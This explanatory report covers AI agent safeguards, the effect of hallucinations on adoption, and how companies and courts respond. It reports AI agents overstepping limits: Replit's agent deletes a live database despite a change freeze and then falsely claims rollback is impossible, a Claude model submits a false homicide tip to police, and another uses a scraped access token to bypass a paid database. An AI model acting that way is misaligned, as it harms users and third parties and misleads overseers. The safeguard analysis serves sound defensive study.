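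Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying attention.

Only six testers refused a command that the automated check had allowed. Using the prompts and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also used the results to justify making the automated check the default, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the study. The experiment is good evidence that routine prompts protect people poorly, but weaker evidence about how much the automated check inconveniences them.

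Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval. A plan describes the job before the work starts, so a person can compare it with what they wanted. Some users will have rejected a plan because they changed their minds, but people evidently read plans more carefully than a long series of commands.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, whose tools let people build software by describing it. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on changes. SFist (2025) adds that the agent ignored an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing."

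The instruction was clear, so the agent doesn't seem to have misunderstood it. The agent told Lemkin that it made the deletion in a panic after database queries returned nothing. That explanation is itself generated text, so it is poor evidence of what caused the action. A false belief that the database was already empty or broken could have led to the deletion, but that is a guess.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore an earlier version of the database. He tried anyway and recovered the data. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." If he had believed the agent's false claim, he could have lost the data permanently.

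Lemkin later told Fortune that the same things would have happened even if he had known more about AI's false statements, but he would have challenged the claim that the data was gone. That might have helped him recover from the deletion sooner.

Replit responded by separating its development database from the live one, improving its rollback system and working on a mode in which the agent could only plan. Separating the databases is the most dependable of these changes, because an agent that can't reach the live data can't delete it, even if it misunderstands the situation or doesn't follow an instruction.

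### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which Claude models took actions on real websites that they shouldn't have. The best-known involved Claude Haiku 4.5, whose job was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18, 2026, it reached a page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police form.

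One of Anthropic's Claude models sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip that mentioned "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, but the page contained no description (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, open accounts, buy things, give out personal data or make destructive submissions, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. The company thinks the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

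The text was harmless as an example of what a person might type into the form, but it became a false statement to the police when the model pressed the real submit button. The case also shows the weakness of a list of forbidden actions, since its writer has to think of every harmful one. Allowing the model only to read pages would have prevented the tip, but it would also have ruled out most of the tasks Anthropic wanted to try.

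Anthropic found the submission on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police in October. The police system had marked the tip as spam and never passed it on, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Lemkin had reason to notice that his database was empty, but nobody at Anthropic was waiting for a reply from the police. When an error affects a stranger, the person who delegated the task may never learn about it, in which case it won't lower their trust in the agent.

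Anthropic describes most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. The agent had no right to get the data that way. Unlike with hallucination, though, the data could be accurate and the report to the user truthful, so an accurate answer doesn't show that an agent acted properly.

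These cases come from evaluations and internal use, and Anthropic says they had minimal real-world impact. Without the total number of tasks, readers can't tell how often such actions occur. Anthropic cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet and built tools that blocked all the cases it had described. Blocking known cases is a necessary test, but it doesn't show how well the tools would handle new ones.

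### What safeguards cost

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, however capable it is. Rabanser and colleagues want reliability requirements to rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful if a person reviews its work but unacceptable otherwise.

A preview is most useful for catching misunderstandings and wrong actions. In the restaurant example, it takes seconds to notice the wrong Friday or a message addressed to the whole company. But the user has to be there to check it, so an agent that works overnight must either wait until morning or carry on without approval. A preview also has to be compulsory. Lemkin had asked for one, but the software didn't make the agent wait for his approval.

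Undo takes less attention, because people need it only after something goes wrong. But they have to notice the error, and many actions can't be undone. A user can easily cancel a restaurant reservation but can't take back an invitation that colleagues have already read. Undo can also remove good work. According to rules quoted by The Stack, Replit's rollback covers the entire development environment, including the user's own edits and the conversation with the AI. Someone who discovers on Thursday an error made on Monday may have to either lose three days of work or fix the error by hand.

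Spending limits reduce the size of a loss but don't make errors less likely, and they can't stop actions that involve no spending, such as the police tip. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought a dozen eggs for $31 without the user's confirmation. A $50 limit would have allowed the purchase, while a $20 limit would have blocked it and most ordinary grocery orders too. Limits therefore work better against large, unusual losses than against small mistakes. They should also cover weekly or monthly totals, because small purchases add up. The bank or payment service should enforce them so that they hold even if the agent disregards its instructions.

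If agents asked for confirmation only before irreversible steps, people would see far fewer prompts. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, Anthropic classified 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, a 50-step task would need 0.4 confirmations on average, compared with 50 if the agent asked before every step. But Claude did the classifying, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. An agent that mostly sends messages and makes bookings would probably need to ask more often.

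Prompts are also more worth reading when the software asks only about risky steps. Suppose reading one takes five cents' worth of time and people stop 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, reading them is worthwhile only if the average dangerous action would cost more than about $370 (0.05 ÷ (0.001 × 0.136)). If one in 20 is dangerous, the figure falls to about $7. People may also read rare prompts more carefully, but Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. A confirmation should therefore state the consequence, such as "This will email 400 people", not just the command.

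Automated checks interrupt people less. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that about 7% of chats under its automated review were interrupted at least once. Such a check can still miss a dangerous action or block a harmless one, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A sandbox, which confines the agent to an isolated part of the computer, gives stronger protection, but Anthropic calls it high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability. That work may be worthwhile to protect a company's database, but few people would do it to have an agent make a dinner reservation.

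Previews, spending limits and confirmation prompts come before the action, so they can't reveal a false report afterwards. To catch one, the user needs evidence from outside the agent, such as a restaurant's confirmation email. Checking it takes a few seconds per task. Software could do some of this checking, for example by letting the agent report a booking only if the restaurant's system had returned a booking number.

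## Whether errors stop people from using conversational AI

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. In September 2026 the company reported 1.2 billion weekly users, apparently across all its products. During the same years, many people told pollsters they doubted what AI tells them.

### Surveys of use and doubt

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026. 49% said they "ever use" an AI chatbot, and 24% used one daily. In 2024, 33% said they had "ever used" one. The new wording leaves out people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so the real increase may be larger than 16 percentage points. In 2026, 60% also said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results.

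Pew put its question about accuracy only to the 2,502 people who didn't use chatbots. They rated five possible reasons for not using them.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about personal information | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
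| Others will judge me | 3% | 11% |

Non-users who called accuracy a major reason make up about 23% of all American adults (45% of 51%). Accurate chatbots wouldn't necessarily win over all of them. The shares citing each major reason add up to 191%, so the average non-user gave nearly two, and someone who isn't interested in chatbots may stay away however accurate they become. Pew's figures also don't separate people who stopped after a wrong answer from people who have only heard that chatbots make mistakes.

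The largest international survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covers AI in general. It included more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and was conducted for the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 66% used AI regularly and 46% were willing to trust it. The same percentage, 66%, relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, a figure that Ryser and colleagues give as a share of employees, and 56% said AI had led them to make mistakes in their work.

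The figure for unchecked output counts people rather than answers, so it treats someone who occasionally skips a check the same as someone who never checks. It is compatible with Warren and colleagues' finding that nearly all users say they check only some answers.

Among programmers, distrust has grown along with use. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports on the question-and-answer site's survey of more than 49,000 developers. The share who used AI tools or planned to use them rose from 76% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, while the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. The share who distrusted their accuracy rose from 31% to 46%, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025).

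These trends are less exact than they look. Waters (2026), in *Stack Overflow Survey*, notes that Stack Overflow recruited respondents mainly through its own channels, which favors its most active users. The 2025 survey also changed its question from whether developers used AI to how often they did (Our World in Data, *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, 2026). Someone who tries a tool once a month might have answered "no" to the old question and "monthly" to the new one.

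### How many people use AI without trusting it

In the 47-country survey, 66% of people used AI regularly and 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it regularly but were unwilling to trust it. That share could be no higher than 54%, the proportion unwilling to trust AI. News reports sometimes combine the figures for use and trust into a claim that neither supports, such as the statement in Desmarais (2025) that a vast majority of people use AI every day although they don't trust its output.

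By the same reasoning, between 30% and 46% of the developers use AI tools, or plan to, and distrust their accuracy, assuming the same people answered both questions. Using AI tools without trusting them is therefore common, but the surveys don't show that it is the norm.

Use and distrust can also rise together without anyone losing trust. Suppose 60 of 100 developers use an AI tool and 30 of those users trust it. The next year, 20 skeptics start using it because their team does. The share of users who trust the tool falls from 50% to 37.5% (30 of 80). To find out whether errors reduced people's trust, researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly.

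### Wrong advice from a shopping assistant

*How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment that Sayyed Khawar Abbas of Corvinus University of Budapest and two colleagues published in August 2026. They first interviewed 25 people in 15 European countries who had come across incorrect AI output while shopping. Then 590 consumers from the same countries each read a short scenario in which an AI assistant recommended a product, either accurately or with a hallucination.

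In a study by Abbas and colleagues, people who read about the hallucination felt much more strongly that the assistant had failed to meet their expectations, averaging 4.48 compared with 2.18. People who felt more let down were more skeptical and more inclined to check. They also thought the assistant less competent and revised their trust in it more. Those who had revised their trust more were less willing to keep using the assistant or buy the product, and more likely to speak badly of it. Once the researchers accounted for the change in trust, the error had no significant direct effect on these intentions.

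The first step is the best supported, because the researchers controlled whether the recommendation was right. The later steps rest on correlations between answers that the same people gave after reading the scenario. Someone who dislikes AI assistants in general may report disappointment, low trust and no wish to buy, without one causing the next.

A large effect at the start of such a chain can also become small by the end. In an invented example, an error raises disappointment by 2.3 points, and a one-point change at each step produces a half-point change at the next. Disappointment affects skepticism, which affects trust, which affects the wish to continue, so the effect on the wish to continue is 2.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.3 points. A shop could therefore learn little from the 2.3-point gap in disappointment about how many customers it would lose.

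Nobody in the experiment bought anything or had used the assistant before. A customer who has had many useful answers from an assistant may forgive a mistake that seems serious in a one-paragraph story. The interviewees wanted companies to fix the cause of errors and found apologies less useful, but the experiment didn't compare these remedies. A notice about how the system worked didn't significantly reduce disappointment.

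*AI Hallucinations in Tourism* (Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez, 2026) found a similar pattern with travel plans. In its first experiment, with 1,004 people, hallucinations in a ChatGPT itinerary made it seem less accurate. People who thought the itinerary less accurate also found it less useful, trusted it less and were less inclined to follow it. Again, the hallucinations had no significant direct effect on people's intention to follow the itinerary.

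Their second experiment, with 241 people, varied the outcome. People were more willing to follow the recommendation after a good outcome than after a bad one, and their willingness fell further when a hallucination came with bad consequences. So a traveler who gets the wrong opening time for a museum may not lose much trust in the assistant if they find a better museum next door.

Shoppers also reject about six in ten of the products that assistants suggest, according to *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026). But people reject products for their price or color too, and a shopper who buys the fourth suggestion may still be happy with the assistant.

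### Why people keep using AI they doubt

People may use conversational AI despite its errors partly because they often use it where errors do little harm, but that can't explain all of the use. In the Pew survey, 51% of chatbot users used them for fun and 48% to make or edit images. But 42% used them for medical advice, and 63% of users with jobs used them for tasks at work. These figures don't measure the stakes exactly, since a medical question can be about a cold or a drug dose.

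People can also ask a serious question without acting on the answer. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people about looking for health information online, 63 of whom had used chatbots for it. Of those 63, about 19% had cross-checked the chatbot's answers and 48% had followed its advice. Both figures were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. Some people who doubt a chatbot may therefore ignore its advice, which takes less effort than checking it. However, the sample of chatbot users is small, and some of them may have wanted only to understand a condition and so had no advice to follow.

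An agent can also save time even if it is often wrong. Suppose a task takes *t* minutes by hand, asking the agent takes *a* minutes and checking its work takes *c* minutes. If the person catches every error and then does the task by hand, the agent saves time as long as its error rate is below

1 − (a + c)/t

If a task takes 30 minutes by hand, and using the agent takes 3 minutes of asking and 9 of checking, the agent saves time on average as long as its error rate is below 1 − 12/30, or 60%. Someone who expects it to be wrong half the time still saves an average of 3 minutes. If checking takes 20 minutes, the limit falls to about 23%. Distrusting an agent is therefore not a reason to avoid it when its work is quick to check.

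Programmers come closest to this case, because they can often run code to see whether it works. Waters describes developers who use AI for drafts and do the checking and debugging themselves. But The Decoder reports that most developers spend more time fixing AI-generated code than they expected, so some may be overestimating how much time they save. In the Pew survey, 61% of chatbot users thought chatbots helped their productivity and 9% thought they hurt it, though the survey didn't measure productivity itself.

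The calculation poorly describes people who don't check. They save even more time, but they also act on errors that a check would have caught. If they never notice those errors, their own experience gives them no reason to stop using the AI.

Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an experiment at the University of California, San Diego. In it, 83.7% of people would buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews, compared with 52.3% after reading the original reviews. The AI hallucinated in 60% of its answers to questions about the products, but that was a separate test, so false statements in the summaries may not have caused the difference. A summary could also be more persuasive because it leaves out complaints. A high error rate doesn't deter buyers who can't see the errors.

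In many experiments on this subject, participants don't have to notice errors themselves. *GAI hallucinations and user dependence*, for instance, used a label to tell participants that an answer was hallucinated. This works well for studying how people react to known errors, but ordinary answers don't come with such labels. Still, unnoticed errors can't fully explain why people keep using AI. Most of the users whom Warren and colleagues surveyed knew they had recently received wrong answers, and they were still using it.

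Pressure from employers could also keep people using AI they distrust, but these surveys contain little direct evidence of it. Melbourne Business School reports that 58% of employees in the 47-country study intentionally used AI at work, which doesn't show whether anyone told them to. According to UNLEASH (2025), 47% admitted using it in ways that could be inappropriate, so many workers may be using AI more freely than their employers would like. Some pressure could come from colleagues instead, for example if everyone else on a team finishes sooner with AI. Pressure at work can't explain why people use chatbots for recipes or entertainment.

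Finally, companies have built AI into products that people already use. In the Pew survey, more adults read AI search summaries (60%) than used chatbots (49%), so at least 11% of adults read the summaries without using a chatbot. Another 10% weren't sure whether they had ever read one. These people didn't have to decide that AI was trustworthy before they came across it. This explanation works less well for ChatGPT, which 44% of adults used, because most people have to open it deliberately. Far fewer used Copilot (17%) or Meta AI (14%), although Microsoft and Meta can show them to people who already use their products.

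Saving time probably explains most deliberate use, because it is a reason to use AI both at work and in private life, even for people who know it makes errors. Built-in AI better explains why people read search summaries. None of the surveys measured how much each reason contributes. The same person may ask ChatGPT for a draft to save time and read a search summary because it appears with the results.

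### What users do after an error

Usage logs record what people do next rather than what they expect to do. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyzed the full ChatGPT histories of 36 American undergraduates, a total of 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. They sorted the messages into 42 types and tested which ones predicted how much a student would use ChatGPT the following week.

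Apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor of more use. They typically came after a student pointed out a mistake, such as a wrongly calculated average, and often included a correction. A week with one standard deviation more apologies was followed by about 31 more interactions the next week. Having to reword a request predicted about 13 fewer interactions. Ammari and colleagues conclude that students find it rewarding when ChatGPT admits a failure and fixes it, and that they gradually use it less when they have to fix the failure themselves.

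A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that a student who argues with ChatGPT until it apologizes is already putting effort into using it, and may have a large assignment that lasts into the following week. The sample is also very small for a model with so many predictors. The study suggests that errors which students notice and ChatGPT corrects don't usually stop students from using it, but it can't show that apologies bring them back.

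Messages in which ChatGPT stated a limitation, such as having no access to current events, predicted about 12 fewer interactions. If the relationship is causal, a model that states its limitations could lose users to one that guesses, at least until those users notice the guessing. A company that judged its models by return visits would then have a reason to prefer models that guess over models that abstain.

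*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined 754 conversations from a public collection, many by users who misunderstood what the chatbot could do. Users tended not to ask again for an image when the reply showed that the chatbot couldn't make one. But a chatbot that couldn't open a web link could still invent a plausible account of the page, and users might keep sending it links.

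The same paper warns that logs make people look more loyal than they are, because those who give up disappear from them. Suppose 100 people get a wrong answer and 40 of them never return. A researcher who studies the next month's conversations will see only the 60 who kept using the chatbot. Even a complete history can mislead, because it ends when it is collected. In Ammari and colleagues' study, a student who seems to have stopped using ChatGPT may have asked it something the day after handing over their history.

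### What it would take to measure the effect on adoption

Conversational AI has grown rapidly, but hallucinations may still have slowed its adoption. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026. If its models had made no errors, it might have had more, say 1.5 billion, or it might have had the same number. Nobody can observe what would have happened, and the effect of errors is hard to isolate because the models also became more capable, more widely available and more accurate over the same years.

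People's own accounts don't settle whether errors stop them from using conversational AI. A non-user who ticks "accuracy" may be giving a respectable reason for a lack of interest, and a user who says they will stop may carry on. One respondent to Ryser and colleagues' survey, who had used ChatGPT to summarize many texts, reacted to its example of a hallucination by writing, "Let's see if I'll stop using ChatGPT altogether." The survey ended there, so it doesn't show whether they stopped.

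Total use can also hide a change in what people use an agent for. Suppose someone asks an agent 20 questions a week, 5 of them about tax. After a wrong answer about a deduction, they take their tax questions elsewhere and ask the agent 5 more about cooking. The log still shows 20 questions a week, even though the error stopped them from using the agent for tax. This would fit the participants in Ryser and colleagues' study who relied on ChatGPT for everyday matters but not for important ones.

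A company could measure the effect better by giving randomly chosen users a more accurate version of the same agent, with the same speed, style and price, and comparing what each group used it for over several months. If more people came back to the more accurate version, errors must have been driving some away. If not, users might be tolerating the errors or failing to notice them. To find out which, the company could tell some randomly chosen users about errors in answers they had already received. If an error could hurt someone, the company should tell the user whether or not they were chosen.

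### People who give up on an accurate agent

People who avoid an agent because of past errors are also worse off if the agent would have done better than what they use instead. In studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen a statistical model make mistakes often preferred their own forecasts, which were worse than the model's.

A wrong impression of an agent's accuracy can last because people who stop using the agent stop learning about it. Suppose 100 people each plan to ask ten questions of an agent that is wrong 5% of the time, and they notice every error and quit after the first error. About 40 of them will quit (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40), having seen an error rate of at least 10%, twice the true rate or more. The other 60 will have seen no errors. If they all judge by their own experience, those who quit will overestimate the error rate and those who stay will underestimate it.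 Those who stay will probably meet an error eventually and correct their impression, but those who quit won't.

If those who quit go back to a method that is wrong 15% of the time, they will get 30 wrong answers to their next 200 questions instead of the chatbot's 10. They may not mind, because people notice familiar mistakes less than a chatbot's. They also lose more by staying away as agents improve, because someone who gave up on ChatGPT in 2023 is judging current models by one several generations old. In the Pew survey, 67% of non-users said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, so most do not expect to have new experience that could change their minds.

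Some people miss out on little by not using conversational AI. Someone who asks a pharmacist instead of a chatbot about a drug may get a better answer, and someone who wants to do their own thinking loses nothing they value by writing their own essay. One non-user in Ryser and colleagues' study wrote, "You are allowed to use your brain more yourself." People are most likely to miss out if they gave up on an agent for tasks that it now does accurately, that are easy to check, and for which they have no better source.

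## How companies and courts have responded to unreliable assistants

Companies decide whether to offer an assistant, and its errors harm them differently from its users. A company may release an assistant that often misleads customers if they bear the whole loss. If the company bears it instead, through compensation or a damaged reputation, it may hold back an assistant that customers would gladly use.

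Suppose an airline's chatbot saves *g* dollars in staff time per answer, and a wrong answer costs the customer *L* dollars. The airline ends up compensating a share *q* of those losses, and each error also costs it *R* dollars in reputation. The airline gains from the chatbot as long as its error rate is below

g/(qL + R)

The table uses invented figures of $4 for *g* and $150 for *L*.

| What the airline pays for errors | Highest error rate at which it still gains |
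|---|---|
| Nothing | No limit |
| Compensation to one affected customer in ten | 27% |
| Compensation to every affected customer | 2.7% |
| Compensation to every affected customer, plus $100 in reputation per error | 1.6% |

If customers value skipping the phone queue at $5, the chatbot is worth using at error rates up to 3.3% (5 ÷ 150), even if they never get compensation. Customers would accept a chatbot that is wrong 2% of the time, but the airline in the last row wouldn't offer it. The airline in the second row would offer a chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time, although its customers would lose far more than they gained.

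One false headline that a broadcaster complains about can damage a company's reputation more than thousands of wrong answers that nobody notices.

### Apple's delayed Siri

In June 2024 Apple announced a version of its assistant, Siri, that would use information from a person's messages and calendar and carry out tasks inside apps. It postponed the release in March 2025. In June 2025 it said the upgrade still wasn't ready and gave no precise date, and an analyst quoted by Fortune (2025) called the silence around Siri "deafening". Waiting also had a downside for Apple, because delay damages a company's reputation.

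Apple unveiled its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, in June 2026. According to Fortune (2026), it can understand personal context and what apps across a device can do, as Apple had promised two years earlier. Apple released it with iOS 27 on September 14, 2026, 27 months after first announcing these features.

Apple executives have given two reasons for the delay to the Siri overhaul. In 2025 Greg Joswiak, the marketing chief, said the earlier version would have had an error rate Apple found unacceptable. A year later Mike Rockwell, who had taken over Siri in 2025, said Apple had a first version working, built on top of the old Siri, but "didn't feel it was really delivering on the vision", according to 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*. Apple then rebuilt Siri from scratch.

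These are separate reasons, because an assistant can make few errors and still be too limited to be worth releasing. The choice of model was probably a third reason. The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* (2026) reports that Apple built Siri AI on a custom version of Google's Gemini model. If Apple's own models weren't good enough, it would have needed time to obtain and adapt another company's, regardless of how many errors it would tolerate. Rockwell's team also wanted the same Siri on every Apple device, from the watch to the car.

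Joswiak's reason is plausible because the planned Siri would take actions as well as answer questions. Since December 2024, Siri had been passing some questions to ChatGPT, which also hallucinates. But those answers were labeled as ChatGPT's, and a wrong one didn't send a message or change a calendar. Apple seems to have been more willing to risk false answers from another company's product than wrong actions by its own assistant.

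Reliability therefore probably helps explain why Apple dropped the first version, but not why the replacement took more than another year. Companies would also rather attribute a delay to high standards than to having fallen behind.

It is hard to tell whether the wait made Siri reliable. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, a MacStories review, Viticci (2026) finds Siri AI's models "subpar compared to the competition" and can't see it replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple factual questions. He still calls it a breath of fresh air, because it comes with the phone, can access its owner's information and can act in the apps people already use. Viticci relies heavily on AI agents in his work, so he is harder to please than most users. He also assesses Siri's capability rather than its reliability, and gives no success rate. A reliability test would repeat the same requests in different wordings, as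 Rabanser and colleagues did with other agents, and then check the calendar and messages to see what Siri had done.

### Apple's news summaries and Google's search summaries

Apple also partly withdrew an AI feature that condensed several iPhone notifications into one line. In December 2024 the BBC complained that a summary of its alerts falsely stated that a murder suspect had shot himself, and more false headlines followed. In January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps but kept them for others, such as messages. It later restored the suspended summaries as an option with a warning.

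In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries above its search results, to everyone in the United States. Some advised people to put glue on pizza or to eat a small rock every day. Google corrected the worst answers, stopped showing summaries for some kinds of search and relied less on jokes and forum posts as sources. It still extended the feature to more than 100 countries by October.

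Greater accuracy is unlikely to be why Google kept its summaries. Neither company published error rates that would allow a comparison, and AI Overviews still make many errors. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the startup Oumi in which AI Overviews using Gemini 3 answered 91% of questions correctly. For 56% of the correct answers, the linked sources didn't support the summary.

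The kind of error may have mattered. Few people will eat a rock because a search engine recommends it, but readers have no reason to doubt a headline about a suspect's death. The false headline also appeared as BBC news, so the BBC could lose readers' trust over something it hadn't written, and it had the means to make its complaint heard. Google's bad advice appeared under Google's name and mostly made Google look foolish.

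Google's feature was also worth much more to it than Apple's was to Apple. Google earns much of its money from search and risked losing users to ChatGPT if it didn't offer direct answers. Apple sells phones, and few people choose one for its one-line news summaries. In the formula, Google had a large *g*, while Apple had a small *g* and a large *R*.

Two cases are too few to separate these explanations. The difference in commercial value seems the most important, because it also explains why Google kept expanding the feature after the jokes died down. The contrast is smaller than it looks, though, since Apple kept most of its summaries and Google removed some of its own.

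### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known legal case about a company's chatbot began on November 11, 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people who travel because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot, customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page where the airline said it didn't accept applications after the trip.

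Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of about 1,640 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline didn't pay. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal explained that Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation. This meant showing that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, and that it made the statement negligently. Moffatt must also have reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

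Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal said a chatbot is part of the airline's website, and the airline is responsible for everything on it.

Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on a linked page. The tribunal replied that the airline hadn't explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. It therefore found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable. Air Canada's last defense cited the terms of its contract with passengers, but failed because the airline didn't submit them.

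The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (The decision contains two $10 slips in addition, both in the airline's favor. Its own figures give damages of $670.88.)

The case did not settle the law, although people often cite it as if it did. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal isn't a court, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. An airline that submitted its contract might do better. The error also may not have been a hallucination. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it before ChatGPT came out, so it may have repeated a badly written script. But the tribunal's reasoning applies to language models too, because the tribunal made no distinction between a statement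 from a chatbot and one on an ordinary page.

Moffatt spent 15 months pursuing a claim for a few hundred dollars without a lawyer. Many customers would have given up. So for small losses, *q* in the formula is probably low even where the law favors the customer, and a company may find it cheaper to pay the occasional customer who persists than to prevent the error.

### German rulings on AI's own statements

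A false answer can also harm someone who never used the assistant. In searches for a Munich publisher's name alongside words such as "scam", Google's AI Overviews falsely linked the company and its subsidiary to subscription traps and other dubious practices. The model had mixed them up with unrelated companies. On May 28, 2026, a Munich regional court ordered Google to stop making the claims.

German law treats an ordinary search engine as an indirect participant, liable for what it links to only after someone reports an obvious violation. The court instead held Google directly liable. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court saw the overview as writing rather than retrieval. The overview answered the question with a "yes", arranged the claims under new headings and made accusations that none of the linked pages contained.

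Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the overview was complete and understandable on its own, so readers had no particular reason to check. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people generally considered it unreliable. The court also reasoned that if Google weren't liable, the victims would have nobody to sue, since the linked websites hadn't made the false claims.

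The order is provisional and bans the statements without awarding damages. Google planned to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). Vetrugno lists three other German decisions that also favour liability. A Hamburg court applied the law on personal reputation to a claim a chatbot had made up. Courts in Frankfurt and Hamm used competition law, though the Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle. The Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, whose decision would outweigh all four rulings.

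### Whether disclaimers protect a company

A disclaimer could help a company by making it unreasonable to rely on the answer, or by forming part of a contract that limits the company's liability. *Moffatt* didn't test either defense, since the decision mentions no warning beside the chatbot's answer and nobody submitted the contract. A contract doesn't protect a company against people like the Munich publishers, who hadn't agreed to one.

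Google's overviews end with the note "AI responses may include mistakes" in small gray type. It is unclear whether the note was there when the false claims appeared. In *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, the law firm TCI doubts that this note is enough and suggests a prominent warning at the top. It also points out that many people who see an overview only wanted an ordinary search, so they may be less aware of the risk than someone who chose to open a chatbot.

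An American court gave disclaimers more weight. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and the answer falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. But the journalist had quickly worked out that the claim was false and never published it, so the case is a poor guide to how a court would rule if the reader had believed the claim and acted on it.

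Blanchard and colleagues conclude that the protection disclaimers give against liability "appears limited". How much they protect a company probably depends on what the person asked. Someone who asks a general chatbot about a stranger's criminal record has been warned and has better sources. But an airline's chatbot is already the most obvious source for the airline's own refund policy, so warning customers that it might be wrong doesn't give them a better place to check. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, but that disclosure doesn't make the answers more accurate.

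General warnings also do little to change how people use an assistant. If courts accepted them as a full defense, companies could avoid paying for errors without preventing any.

### Invented citations in court

Courts have been even stricter with people who submit AI's errors to them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six judicial decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the judge and the opposing lawyers questioned them, they submitted supposed copies of the decisions, also generated by ChatGPT. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, more for standing by the invented decisions than for the original mistake.

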